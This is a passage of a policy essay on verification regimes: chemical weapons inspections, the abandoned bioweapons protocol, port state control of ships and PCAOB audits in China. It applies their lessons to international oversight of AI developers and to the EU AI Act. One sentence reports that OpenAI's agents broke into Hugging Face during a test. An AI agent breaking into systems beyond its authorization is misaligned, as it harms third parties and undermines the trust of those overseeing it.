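| Schedule 2 | BZ; amiton; thiodiglycol | 1 kg; 100 kg; 1 tonne | 10 kg; 1 tonne; 10 tonnes | 48 hours | 96 hours |
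| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |
| Other production plants | Unlisted organic chemicals | 200 tonnes in all, or 30 tonnes of one containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |

Plants that fall between the declaration and inspection thresholds file paperwork but get no routine visits. A factory that uses five tonnes a year of thiodiglycol, an ingredient of mustard gas, must declare it, but inspectors can make a routine visit only if the factory uses more than ten. The duty to declare Schedule 2 chemicals covers plants that make, process or consume them, or did so in the past three years. For Schedule 3 chemicals, the duty covers only plants that make them, so a company that buys phosgene to make plastics does not have to declare it.

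These thresholds are the same in every country, but chemical plants are not spread evenly, and routine inspectors have nothing to visit in a country with no plant above the thresholds. The American Chemical Society counted more than 5,500 inspections between April 1997 and June 2014, including those at weapons stores and destruction plants, on the territory of just over 80 members. The treaty had about 190 members by then, according to *Challenge Inspection Regime of the CWC*, from the Indian defence institute IDSA. So roughly a hundred members had never hosted an inspection. Britain, by contrast, receives about ten a year.

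Countries with large chemical industries get the most inspections, but their individual plants may get fewer. The treaty caps the combined number of inspections a country can receive each year at its Schedule 3 and other production plants. The cap is three plus 5 percent of the sites it has declared in those classes, or 20, whichever is lower. A country with 20 sites can therefore receive up to four inspections a year, one with 100 sites up to eight, and one with 340 or more up to 20. If the OPCW used the whole allowance and spread it evenly, it would inspect each plant every five years in a country with 20 sites and every 50 years in a country with 1,000.

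A company in a small industrial country could therefore complain about its rivals in a large one, much as West Germany and Japan did over nuclear inspections. The cap also weakens assurance as the industry grows, because beyond 340 sites a country can add plants in these classes without raising the number of inspections permitted. *The Future of Chemical Weapons* (Tucker, 2010) lists the global spread of chemical manufacturing among the trends eroding the treaty.

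The OPCW has some freedom in choosing sites. It selects Schedule 2 plants according to risk, and uses a weighted lottery for Schedule 3 and other production plants that accounts for the plant's characteristics and a fair spread between regions. No plant in these classes can receive more than two routine visits a year.

### What happens at the plant

The UK government's *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2016) describes a routine inspection. The OPCW notifies the government, which telephones the company and forms a small escort team. Usually two to four inspectors arrive, or up to six if they plan to take samples. At the airport, British officials open the inspectors' written orders, check their passports and compare their equipment with an approved list.

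The company then briefs the inspectors for up to three hours, because they know little about the plant beyond its declaration. They may tour the site before agreeing a plan for the visit. They ask to see production plants, control rooms, warehouses and waste treatment, and also less obvious places such as disused buildings and first aid rooms. They can question staff and read records, but they don't operate the equipment.

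Much of the work is checking the plant's records. Inspectors add up what the plant bought, made, used, sold and threw away, and check whether the quantities balance. If a plant made 50 tonnes of a chemical and can account for only 42, its operator has to explain the other eight. The records normally go back three years for Schedule 1 and 2 sites, but only one year for other sites.

Inspections include sampling only occasionally, mostly at Schedule 2 plants. Site staff draw the sample while inspectors watch, and the inspectors try to analyse it on site with their own equipment. If they need to send it away, the treaty requires at least two OPCW-approved laboratories to test it. Off-site testing needs the host state's consent at Schedule 3 and other production plants, but elsewhere the inspectors decide.

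Companies protect trade secrets through "managed access". They may cover a piece of equipment, log off unrelated computers, remove papers or let only one or two inspectors into a room. They can also let inspectors pick one filing cabinet at random instead of opening them all. The British guide advises using these measures sparingly because heavy use looks suspicious. Officials make sure that inspectors erase their hard drives before leaving and take nothing away without the company's permission.

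Within 24 hours of finishing, the team writes up its preliminary findings, and the company can point out errors or sensitive information. Small discrepancies, such as an out-of-date address or a wrong production range, are common. Inspectors report an "uncertainty", which is more serious, if missing records or blocked access stop them from confirming that a plant has not diverted chemicals. The UK government says uncertainties are very rare, and a British company that causes one may face prosecution.

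Most companies therefore need to set aside only a few days of staff time every few years. The guide also asks them to provide lunch so that inspectors can keep working. Members pay for the inspectorate through the OPCW budget. This looks bearable even for a fairly small firm, and the chemical industry probably accepted inspections because they are short. In 24 hours, an inspector can check a declaration against records but would struggle to uncover a careful fraud.

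### The inspection that nobody has requested

Routine inspectors, like the nuclear inspectors in Iraq, can miss work that a state never declared. The CWC therefore lets any member demand a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory, declared or not, and the accused state has no right to refuse.

The requesting state explains its concern to the OPCW's director-general and its 41-member Executive Council. Most international bodies make it hard to start an investigation, but this inspection goes ahead unless the Council votes to stop it within 12 hours. Stopping it takes three quarters of all Council members, or 31 votes, and the Council must consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the decision. The accused state may get as little as 12 hours' notice before inspectors arrive.

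The host state must bring the inspectors to the edge of the site within 36 hours of their landing and let them in within 108 hours of landing. While they wait, they can watch the exits, search departing goods vehicles under managed access, and take air and soil samples in a strip 50 metres wide around the perimeter, but they can't search people or private cars leaving the site. Once inside, they negotiate with the host over what they may see. The host can protect military secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, but if it refuses access, it must offer another way to settle the concern. The inspection can then last up to 84 hours.

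No member has ever requested a challenge inspection, according to the UK government, although Britain and others have held practice runs with the OPCW. The reasons are partly guesswork, because governments seldom explain why they did not do something. In the treaty's early years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of breaking it but never asked for an inspection. A government must give grounds for its request, which may expose an intelligence source. If inspectors find nothing, the accused state can claim to be innocent, even if it removed the evidence during the four and a half days before they got in. It might also demand an inspection in return.

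Syria was the obvious case for a challenge inspection. It joined the convention in 2013 under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and chemical attacks continued. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have demanded a challenge inspection in April 2018 instead of bombing Syrian sites. The bombing did give the allies less evidence to put before other members than an inspection would have. But OPCW investigators were already working in Syria under a separate arrangement, and it took them a week after reaching Damascus to get to the site of that month's attack. A challenge inspection would have given them a stronger legal right to go there, but it would not have made the road safer or the Syrian government more cooperative.

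The unused power to request a challenge inspection may still deter cheating, because a government can't know that its neighbours will never use it, though this effect seems hard to measure. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) still includes challenge inspections among the ways to find undeclared AI chips. Under the CWC, equal assurance about undeclared work depends on governments being willing to make an accusation, and so far none has been.

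### How the United States made its duties lighter

The US Senate approved the CWC five days before it took effect, subject to a long list of conditions. The following year Congress passed a law to carry out the treaty. Part of that law, section 6727 of the U.S. Code, lets the President deny a request to inspect any American facility if an inspection "may pose a threat to the national security interests of the United States". The law also forbids sending samples to a laboratory outside American territory.

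The U.S. Code also requires every inspection to be authorised by the US National Authority, the State Department office responsible for the treaty. If a site's owner objects to a challenge inspection, it requires a criminal search warrant based on probable cause. Probable cause could be hard to establish, since the purpose of a challenge inspection is to find out whether a suspicion is justified.

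These exceptions differ in how far they depart from the treaty. The warrant requirement has some basis in the text, which lets a state take account of its constitutional rules on searches and property. The President's power to refuse an inspection has much less basis, because the treaty lets a host limit what inspectors see for national security reasons but still requires it to admit them and help resolve the concern. Keeping samples in the country is consistent with the treaty at Schedule 3 and other production plants, where the host can already refuse to let samples leave. It conflicts with the inspectors' rights at Schedule 1 and 2 sites and in challenge inspections, the visits most likely to involve a serious suspicion.

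Supporters of the exceptions worried about national security and confidential business information. A foreign laboratory could learn much about a company's process from a sample, and an inspector at a defence site might see things unrelated to chemical weapons. Issues in Science and Technology's *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban* replies that the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the chemical industry had all accepted the treaty's verification measures, and calls the remaining fears in Congress false. It argues that inspectors would rarely need to send samples away, but that detailed analysis of those samples could be crucial to showing whether a country had cheated.

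The critics seem right about the samples. The United States has had OPCW-approved laboratories, so testing could continue there, but other members would have to trust laboratories in the country under suspicion. American officials would be unlikely to accept this arrangement from Iran. Other governments can also copy the exception, and the United States would then lose a tool it wanted to use abroad. No president is known to have used the power to refuse an inspection, so the practical damage may be small, but other members can't count on getting into an American site in a serious dispute.

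The same law, the U.S. Congress' *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998*, has a better answer to the fear of leaks. It lets a company sue the American government if an inspector discloses its secrets. Once the company presents enough evidence for its claim, the government has to disprove it. The law also orders sanctions of at least ten years against an inspector whose actions make the United States liable, and against foreign companies that knowingly helped to spread the secrets. A foreign government that did so faces at least five years of sanctions. These measures compensate companies and discourage spying without keeping inspectors out. However, they could also deter honest inspectors, whose assets could be frozen for a decade if the government loses a lawsuit in which they are not defendants.

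Delay also reduced the American burden. The Federal Register (1999) published detailed rules for American chemical companies on 30 December 1999, 32 months after the treaty took effect. Until the United States had such rules in place, OPCW inspectors visited chemical plants in Europe and Asia but not those of their American competitors. The rule formally applied equally to all members, but for those three years the United States, which had pressed hardest for strict inspections in the negotiations, bore almost none of the industrial burden.

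### What happens to states outside

The treaty cannot impose inspections on non-members, but it can restrict which chemicals members sell to them. The restrictions are looser for chemicals that are more widely used in industry.

- Members may transfer Schedule 1 chemicals only to other members, for permitted purposes, and both sides must normally notify the OPCW 30 days in advance. The recipient may not pass them on.
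- Since 29 April 2000, members may not buy Schedule 2 chemicals from non-members or sell to them. For the first three years they could still sell with a certificate of peaceful use.
- Members may sell Schedule 3 chemicals to a non-member if its government certifies what they are for, who will use them, and that nobody will re-export them. Members were to consider tougher rules after five years, but they have never agreed on a ban.

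The treaty places no such limits on the unlisted chemicals from other production plants, so a non-member loses some useful ingredients but keeps most of its chemical trade. Unlike the nuclear suppliers, CWC members can't supply Schedule 2 chemicals to an outsider in exchange for putting one plant under inspection. The outsider has to join the treaty and accept all of its terms.

Four states remain outside the convention. Israel signed in 1993 but has not ratified, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have not joined. Egypt has long linked its position to Israel's nuclear weapons, and Israel cites regional threats. North Korea, widely believed to have a large chemical arsenal, is already under heavy sanctions, so losing a few more imports is unlikely to persuade it to join. South Sudan has very little chemical industry that losing imports could harm.

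Trade probably did help bring in countries with large exporters. During the American ratification debate, the chemical industry's trade association warned that staying out could cost its members as much as $600 million a year in sales, and it lobbied hard for the treaty. Membership grew from 87 states when the CWC took effect to about 125 two years later. But most of those governments had signed in 1993 or soon after and may only have needed time to ratify. Syria, the most important late arrival, joined to avoid an attack. The trade rules gave industrial states a good reason to join, but they have done little to persuade governments that see chemical weapons as part of their security.

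### The biological treaty that got no inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, also applies the same ban to every member, but it has no inspectorate. From 1995 its members negotiated a protocol to add one. The 2001 draft would have required members to declare their biodefence programmes, highest-security laboratories and certain other sites. A new organisation would have visited some declared sites at random to check that the declarations were accurate, and investigated suspected violations at a member's request.

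On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations that the United States could not support the draft, even with changes. Several other governments wanted amendments, but only the United States rejected the whole approach. In December it proposed ending the negotiators' mandate, and the talks never resumed.

Mahley's main argument was that the protocol would not catch cheats. A chemical arsenal requires tonnes of material, so a threshold in tonnes makes sense. A biological weapons programme can start from a vial and grow what it needs in ordinary fermenters, and a laboratory can clean up before inspectors arrive. Much of the work also looks like legitimate research, because developing a vaccine requires growing the pathogen. A visit that found nothing would therefore prove little, and might make a guilty state look compliant.

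He also argued that the protocol would expose honest countries' secrets. American drug and biotechnology companies spend years developing a strain or a production method, and an experienced visitor might learn something valuable just by seeing the equipment. At biodefence sites, a list of the threats a country is studying would also reveal which ones it can't yet defend against. Equal rules would have affected the United States most because it had the world's largest drug industry and biodefence programme. American officials also worried about export controls, which some developing countries wanted the protocol to loosen.

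European governments and many arms control specialists replied that nobody expected the visits to prove a state innocent. Declarations would give other governments something to compare with their own intelligence, and a state with a secret programme would have to lie repeatedly and keep its story consistent. The draft also let the host decide how much visitors could see during random visits, and CWC inspectors had already been entering chemical plants under managed access for four years. Supporters added that American negotiators, who now complained that the visits were too weak, had pushed to weaken them.

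The dispute over biodefence sharpened in September 2001, when the New York Times reported on secret American projects. The CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb, and the Pentagon had assembled a small germ factory from commercial equipment to see whether terrorists could do it. Officials called the work defensive and legal. Critics thought that the bomb, at least, might have breached the treaty, and that declarations would have forced the government to explain such projects to other members.

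Mahley was probably right that the visits would have missed a well-hidden programme, but the alternative was no checks, so his objection is weaker than it sounds. The argument about drug companies is harder to judge. Chemical companies had secrets too, yet they helped work out the CWC's inspection rules and lobbied for the treaty, while the American drug industry opposed routine visits throughout. Part of the reason may be that chemical companies stood to lose sales if their country stayed out. The biological draft had no comparable ban on trade with non-members, so drug companies risked no such loss by opposing it.

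## Ships and company audits, where inspection reached those who had not agreed to it

The chemical treaty can limit what its members sell to a country outside it, but it can't require inspections of that country's factories. By contrast, a foreign ship that enters a port, or a foreign company that sells shares in New York, has to accept the local checks even if its own government never agreed to them. This kind of rule is a market-access condition, meaning that anyone who wants to sell, list or dock in a jurisdiction must accept its checks.

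### Ships from countries outside the treaty

The owner of a merchant ship can choose the country in which to register it. That country, called the flag state, has the main responsibility for surveying the ship and issuing its safety and pollution certificates. Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands have three of the world's largest fleets, mostly owned by people and companies elsewhere. If a treaty bound only its members' ships, an owner who found compliance expensive could re-register in a country that had not joined.

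The *International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution from Ships* (MARPOL), adopted in 1973, covers ships from non-member countries in Article 5(4). When such a ship enters a member's port, the member must apply the convention's requirements as far as necessary to give it "no more favourable treatment" than other ships get. A protocol to SOLAS, the main safety convention, has the same rule. *Ships of Non-Parties*, maritime data company RISK4SEA's copy of the international inspection procedures, lists four more agreements with the rule, covering loading limits, crew training, hull paints and ballast water.

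The non-member's government takes on no duty under this rule. A state can set conditions for entry to its ports because they lie within its territory. A shipowner who dislikes the conditions can trade elsewhere, though few can afford to avoid every port in Europe, America and East Asia.

A non-member's ship may even get a stricter inspection than a member's. An officer normally starts with a ship's certificates and general condition, and goes further only on finding clear grounds for concern. A non-member's ship lacks the convention's certificates, so the officer has to judge from the ship itself whether it is about as safe and clean as the convention requires. European Union law calls for a more detailed inspection of these ships. The rule forbids only more favourable treatment, so it allows this extra burden, which gives owners a reason to want their flag state to join.

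An older text of the European port authorities' agreement, published by the Latvian legal database Likumi.lv, also rules out more favourable treatment for "ships below convention size". The inspecting officer has no detailed requirements to check on such a ship and must rely on judgement, but the owner can't excuse a dangerous ship by saying it is under the threshold. A law on AI developers could treat its threshold the same way, sparing small developers the paperwork without exempting them from every check.

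MARPOL does not apply to warships, naval auxiliaries or other state ships on non-commercial service. The nuclear system similarly exempts military material.

MARPOL's members now register nearly all the world's merchant tonnage. It isn't clear how much of the growth in membership came from the port rule, since many governments also wanted cleaner coasts. But the rule removed one of the main commercial reasons for staying out.

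### One standard, with visits at different intervals

The Paris Memorandum of Understanding (Paris MoU) coordinates port inspections by the maritime authorities of 27 countries, most of them in Europe, plus Canada. Russia was a member until the others suspended it in May 2022. The authorities check every ship against the same conventions but inspect some much more often. The Paris MoU's *Selection scheme* sets the interval between inspections by a ship's risk class, and its *Annex 9 Inspection Type and Clear Grounds* (2016) sets how thorough a periodic inspection is.

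| Risk class | When the next visit falls due | Visits in three years at the longest interval | Usual periodic inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 5 to 6 months after the last | 6 | Expanded |
| Standard | 10 to 12 months | 3 | Initial, then more detailed if the officer finds clear grounds |
| Low | 24 to 36 months | 1 | Initial, then more detailed if the officer finds clear grounds |

Officers may inspect a ship once its window opens and must do so once the window closes. They also make extra visits after certain serious events, and each visit restarts the wait for the next window. Tankers, gas carriers, bulk carriers and passenger ships more than 12 years old get the expanded inspection whatever their class.

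A database recalculates each ship's risk class every night. According to the Danish Maritime Authority's *Ship risk profile*, a ship gets two points towards the high-risk class if its operating company has a low or very low rating, and one point for two or more detentions in three years. To be low-risk, a ship needs a well-rated company, a well-rated flag, and no more than five faults at any inspection in the past three years.

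Shipping therefore applies the same rule to everyone, but the burden of inspection varies, largely with the shipowner's conduct. A shipowner can reduce inspections by maintaining the ship and choosing a better flag, whereas the burden under the nuclear formula depended mostly on the size and type of a country's industry. The shipping approach seems fairer, and it also sends inspectors to the ships where they are most likely to find problems.

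The formula that rates flags is harder on small fleets, however. The Paris MoU takes a detention rate of 7 percent as its yardstick and allows a margin for chance. For a flag with N inspections over three years, the most detentions it can have and still reach the top category, the white list, is approximately:

0.07 × N − 0.5 − 1.645 × √(0.07 × 0.93 × N)

Panama had 5,731 inspections from 2023 to 2025, so its limit for the white list was 369 detentions. It had 338, or 5.9 percent, and made the list. India had only 45 inspections, for which the formula gives a limit just below zero, so a single detention was enough to keep it off the white list. It had one, a rate of 2.2 percent, and was placed on the lower-ranked grey list.

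This result makes statistical sense, because one detention in 45 inspections is weak evidence of how safe Indian ships are in general. But a ship can qualify as low-risk only if its flag is on the white list, so a well-run Indian ship must expect at least three inspections in three years, while an equally well-run Panamanian ship might get one. A small AI developer would have a similar problem under a scheme that rewarded a long, clean record, because it would have had few audits.

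Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 16,474 inspections. Inspectors found at least one fault in 9,879 of them and detained ships in 688, or 4.18 percent, up from 4.03 percent in 2024. A detained ship usually can't leave until its owner fixes the serious faults, so the owner loses money every day. The authorities also banned 19 ships from the region's ports. Over the three years to 2025, detention rates varied by flag from 1.3 percent for Norway to 32 percent for Cameroon.

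American inspectors apply largely the same conventions but detain ships much less often. The U.S. Coast Guard's *2025 Port State Control Annual Report Posted* (2026) reports 8,999 safety examinations and a detention rate of 0.85 percent, about a fifth of the European figure. Part of the gap may reflect which ships visit American ports and how officers select them for inspection. Officers probably also differ in what they consider serious enough to hold a ship. Shared conventions do not ensure equal treatment when different inspectorates apply them.

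The larger weakness is that some ships don't come to port. The Paris MoU is concerned about substandard ships that pass through its members' coastal waters without stopping, and so fall outside the regular inspection system. The best-known examples are old tankers carrying sanctioned oil to buyers in Asia. Foreign ships generally have a right of passage through coastal waters, so officers have much less power over them there than in port. Maritime Professional's *Paris MoU Tackles Fraudulent Certificates* (2026) also describes a growing number of ships with false registrations. An owner with customers elsewhere can avoid the port inspectors, but an oil spill from a passing ship would still damage the members' coasts.

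### Why China kept American inspectors out

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects accounting firms that audit companies listed in the United States. Congress created it in 2002 after the accounting scandal at Enron, an energy company whose auditor had approved misleading accounts. PCAOB inspectors choose some of a firm's audits and read the working papers, such as contracts, bank confirmations and the auditor's notes, to check whether the auditor had enough evidence to approve the accounts.

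This duty also applies to foreign firms, and the PCAOB inspects firms in more than 50 jurisdictions. But it could not inspect firms in mainland China, or Hong Kong firms' work on mainland companies, although Chinese companies had raised large sums in New York. Chinese authorities considered inspections by a foreign regulator on their territory an infringement of sovereignty. They also argued that working papers might contain state secrets. A state oil company's papers could describe its reserves or its dealings with ministries, and an internet company's papers could contain personal data on millions of people. Rules issued in 2009 kept the papers in China and required Chinese agencies to lead any inspection there.

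The fear of exposing secrets had some basis, but the result was bad for investors, because a company audited in Shanghai could sell shares on the same exchange as one audited in Chicago without the same check on its auditor. The danger became obvious in April 2020, when the Chinese coffee chain Luckin, then listed in New York, disclosed that staff had invented about $300 million in sales. Inspecting its auditor might not have prevented the fraud, but the scandal helped persuade Congress to act.

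The Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which became law in December 2020, requires the PCAOB to consider each year whether a foreign government's position prevents it from inspecting audit firms completely. If so, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American markets, identifies the companies that use those firms and makes them disclose more about themselves. If a company is identified three years in a row, the SEC must ban trading in its shares. Congress shortened the period to two years in December 2022.

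American law could not compel the Chinese government to admit inspectors, so the Act penalized the companies that used the uninspected auditors. The SEC's *PCAOB Agreement with China on Audit Inspections and Investigations* estimated that roughly 200 companies worth between $1 trillion and $2 trillion faced a ban. Those companies could not open the working papers themselves, but their potential losses gave Beijing a financial reason to do so.

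### The agreement of 2022 and what inspectors found

On 26 August 2022, the PCAOB and two Chinese authorities signed an agreement with three main terms (PCAOB, 2022). American inspectors would choose which firms, audits and suspected violations to examine without consulting Chinese officials. They would see complete working papers and keep the information they needed, except that they could view but not copy a limited class of sensitive material, such as personal data. They could also directly interview and take testimony from the people involved.

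Erica Williams, then the PCAOB's chair, warned that this was complete access on paper and that the real test would be in practice. More than 30 of its staff then spent nine weeks in Hong Kong inspecting two firms, KPMG Huazhen from the mainland and PricewaterhouseCoopers in Hong Kong. They deliberately included audits that China had previously refused to open, such as those of large state-owned companies. Chinese regulators passed on the documents without withholding any and arranged for witnesses to appear, but they had no say in what the PCAOB chose to inspect. In December 2022 the PCAOB withdrew its finding that China was obstructing inspections, which removed the threat of a ban.

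The PCAOB published its first results in May 2023. Inspectors found serious deficiencies in all four audits they examined at KPMG Huazhen and in three of four at PricewaterhouseCoopers, meaning that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for its conclusions. The PCAOB said first inspections in other countries had produced similar results. The companies' accounts may still have been accurate, and eight audits chosen partly for their risk can't represent the whole market, but investors had been relying on audits with weaknesses that nobody outside the firms had been able to check. In November 2023 the regulator fined three Chinese firms and four individuals a total of $7.9 million, according to the PCAOB's *All International Updates*.

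The arrangement was still working in October 2026, though Washington was examining it more closely. China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026) reports that the PCAOB's new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, watched inspections in Shanghai and met senior regulators in Beijing. It was the first such visit to the mainland by a head of the agency. Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026) adds that the American side repeated that it would not lower its standards in China. The agreement depends on inspectors continuing to get what they ask for, because the PCAOB can revive the threat of a trading ban if they don't.

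The threat of a ban very probably persuaded China to grant access. *Statement on PCAOB's Determinations Regarding Public Accounting Firms* (2022) notes that access took more than 15 years and an act of Congress. The agreement came only 20 months after the Act. China may also have wanted to reassure foreign investors during a difficult period for its economy, but it could have done that years earlier.

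Two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would withdraw from the New York Stock Exchange. The PCAOB could still inspect their past audits, but it would eventually be unable to inspect later ones. As with the tankers, the threat of exclusion worked less well on companies that had an alternative, and these five could raise money in Shanghai and Hong Kong.

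### Certifying states instead of developers

Robert Trager, Ben Harack and colleagues proposed a market-access condition for AI, called jurisdictional certification, in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). States would create an International AI Organization to set minimum standards and check whether each state's laws and regulators enforced them. The organisation would certify states rather than companies, and each state would license and inspect its own developers.

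Certified states would refuse to import goods whose supply chains include AI from an uncertified state. They could also stop exporting specialised chips and other AI inputs to that state. The proposal suggests making both restrictions a requirement for certification, so a state that kept trading freely with outsiders could lose its own certificate. Each new member would then further restrict trade for the states that stayed out.

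Trager and colleagues borrow from organisations that already assess states. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well governments supervise their airlines. The United States makes its own assessments against the same standards, and airlines from a country that fails can't add routes to American airports. The International Maritime Organization audits flag states, and under the Paris MoU a ship can qualify as low-risk only if its flag state has been audited. The Financial Action Task Force, which combats money laundering, has only about 40 members, but it and its regional partners assess more than 200 jurisdictions. It publishes lists of those with serious weaknesses, and banks elsewhere then become more suspicious of payments from them, which makes ordinary business slower and more expensive.

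Certifying states would avoid some of the disputes that held up nuclear and chemical inspections. Developers would show their secrets to their own country's regulator, so no foreign inspector would need to enter a laboratory. A government that rejects foreign inspectors might accept a review of its own regulator. The proposal also leaves out military AI, which it predicts states will be least willing to submit to outside oversight.

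But a certificate for a state gives only indirect assurance about its developers. A government with one successful AI company may not want to find fault with it, just as a flag state that earns registration fees may not want to lose a shipowner. Even a respectable flag state can miss many faults. Liberia is on the Paris MoU's white list, yet inspectors in the ports its ships visited detained them 276 times between 2023 and 2025. Trager's scheme would probably need a similar outside check, such as a right for the international body to examine a sample of developers itself.

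### Whether a model has to dock

Port inspectors can rely on trading ships having to enter a port somewhere, and the PCAOB can rely on companies wanting to sell shares. AI models reach people in several ways, some of which leave a government with much less that it can refuse.

A developer that sells access to a model over the internet is in a fairly similar position to the shipowner. A government can forbid local businesses to buy the service and tell app stores and payment companies not to handle it. Determined individuals may get around the ban, but a developer can't easily build a large business on customers who have to hide. The European Union already applies its AI rules to foreign developers on its market, and a developer with many European customers has a strong reason to comply.

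An open-weight model is much harder to keep out. DeepSeek, for example, has published models that anyone can download and run. A government could order local hosting companies to remove an uninspected model, but copies would remain on private computers and on servers abroad. The developer may earn little from foreign users, so losing them would not hurt it much. Port officers can hold a defective ship until it is repaired, but nobody can recall a model from everyone who has a copy. Any useful check would have to come before publication, when a foreign government has the least control.

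The proposed ban on goods that embody AI raises a different difficulty, because a customs officer inspecting a container of furniture can't tell whether a designer in an uncertified country used AI to draw the chairs. The importing state could demand records from every supplier, but false records would be hard to detect. It could instead assume that most goods from the country involve AI and ban them all. For a large economy, this would nearly end trade, and few governments would carry out such a threat over one uninspected laboratory.

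Models used only inside the company that developed them are like tankers that pass a coast without stopping at its ports. A company may use its most capable system for research, or to build the next one, long before it sells any product based on it. The system can cause harm in other countries even if no such product is sold there. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, when no customer was using them.

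Company auditing offers a partial answer. When a Chinese company sells shares in New York, American inspectors can read the papers on its factories and bank accounts in China, so the condition covers the whole company. A law could similarly require any developer that sells one model in a country to open all its models to inspectors, including those it uses internally. This would burden developers much more than a check on the public product, so more of them might give up the market. It would also miss state laboratories and private companies that sell nothing there.

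Chips may give governments better control, because they are physical goods and only a few companies make the most advanced ones. A state can refuse to supply them to a developer whether or not the developer wants customers abroad. But the state can't take back chips already delivered, and those outside the agreement may learn to make their own. Export controls have given China a strong reason to try.

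Even where a developer needs the market, the Paris MoU's intervals would not transfer easily, because a visit every two or three years would be too rare for even the most trusted frontier developer. A ship keeps the same hull for decades, so last year's inspection reveals much about its condition today, but frontier developers replace their models every few months. A good record might show that a company is careful, but it would be less informative about a new model with abilities that no previous one had.

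### When access is worth refusing

The best argument for market-access conditions is that they don't require the outsider's consent. If two rival developers need the same certificate to sell in the same market, neither gains anything there by refusing inspection. The Chinese audit case also shows that such a condition can succeed after years of negotiation have failed, even against a government that sees inspection as a matter of sovereignty.

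The condition works only if the government is willing to refuse access, and refusal also hurts people at home. A trading ban on 200 Chinese companies would have harmed their American shareholders. Excluding a cheap foreign model would raise costs for the local businesses that use it. When nuclear suppliers had to choose between their own condition and access to India's market, they gave India an exemption. A government can more credibly threaten to exclude a developer with few local customers, but that developer has little reason to care.

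Market-access conditions also favour large economies. The United States and the European Union can each set terms that foreign companies will take seriously, while most countries would have to act together to do so. Outsiders have no vote on those terms. A government may use an inspection rule to protect its own developers, or suspect others of doing so and retaliate. China could demand that American developers admit Chinese inspectors, but this would put little pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic, which don't offer their models there. It would have more effect on an American company with factories or large sales in China.

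Trade law puts some limits on favouritism. In the 1990s, the United States banned shrimp from countries that did not require fishing nets that let sea turtles escape. The World Trade Organization's appeal judges ruled against the ban in 1998. They accepted that a country could restrict imports to protect turtles, but found that the United States had negotiated seriously with only some exporters and had insisted on essentially its own rules. The United States then changed the programme to accept measures that were comparable in effectiveness, and the judges upheld it in 2001. The appeal body has not functioned since 2019, so a state that objected to an AI import ban might never get a final ruling. But under the judges' reasoning, a ban would probably be easier to defend if it accepted different national checks that gave the same assurance.

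## The European Union's AI Act and its code of practice

The European Union already makes foreign AI developers accept checks as a condition of selling there. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, places duties on any company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the Union's market, wherever the company is based. Such models, including those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do many different tasks, and other firms can build them into their own products. The duties took effect on 2 August 2025. The European Commission, the Union's executive, gained the power to enforce them a year later and does so through its AI Office.

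### Which developers owe what

Every provider of a general-purpose model has some documentation and openness duties. Providers have heavier duties for models with "systemic risk", which means large-scale risk from the most advanced capabilities. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) sets out the duties, and SCAI's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* gives the delay for older models.

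| Kind of model | What its provider owes |
|---|---|
| General-purpose, no systemic risk | Technical documentation; information for companies that build on the model; a copyright policy; a public summary of the training content |
| The same, but open source on the Act's conditions | The copyright policy and the summary |
| Systemic risk, open or closed | All four basic duties, plus model evaluations and adversarial tests; reduction of systemic risks; reports of serious incidents; protection against theft and cyberattack |
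| On the market before 2 August 2025 | The duties for its kind, but only from 2 August 2027 |

The Act presumes systemic risk once a model's training has used more than 10^25 FLOP, or arithmetic operations. A common estimate for a language model is:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the fragments of words it learns from. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold. Training it on 20 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above it. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size, but the Commission may disagree.

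Some capable models fall below the threshold. The Chinese company DeepSeek published DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and described it as comparable to leading American models. The model used 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the threshold. The Commission can still designate such a model because of its capabilities, but it has to justify doing so, whereas the developer of a model above the threshold has to argue for an exemption.

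The threshold may also cover too many developers. In a statement included in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the independent experts who led the drafting of the code of practice said they had assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties when they wrote the safety chapter. They cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass 10^25 FLOP within a few years, and urged the Commission to raise the threshold or add tests of capability. Without such a change, duties meant for frontier developers will increasingly apply to companies well behind the frontier.

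The systemic-risk duties apply whether or not a developer publishes its model's weights. They also apply to small developers, since the Act has no revenue threshold like the one in California's SB 53. The code reduces some of the work for small and medium-sized firms and for "small mid-caps", which have fewer than 750 employees. These firms may write less detailed reports, assign risk oversight to one board member, and ask the AI Office for help with outside testing.

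### Military work, research and models nobody sells

The Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever builds them. A developer that sells one model to both the public and an army still has duties for the public model, but a system built only for the army is exempt. This exclusion resembles those for nuclear submarine fuel and warships, and it likewise limits what outsiders can know.

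Another exclusion covers research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. A company may also use a model only for internal work without placing it on the market, as long as the work is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights.

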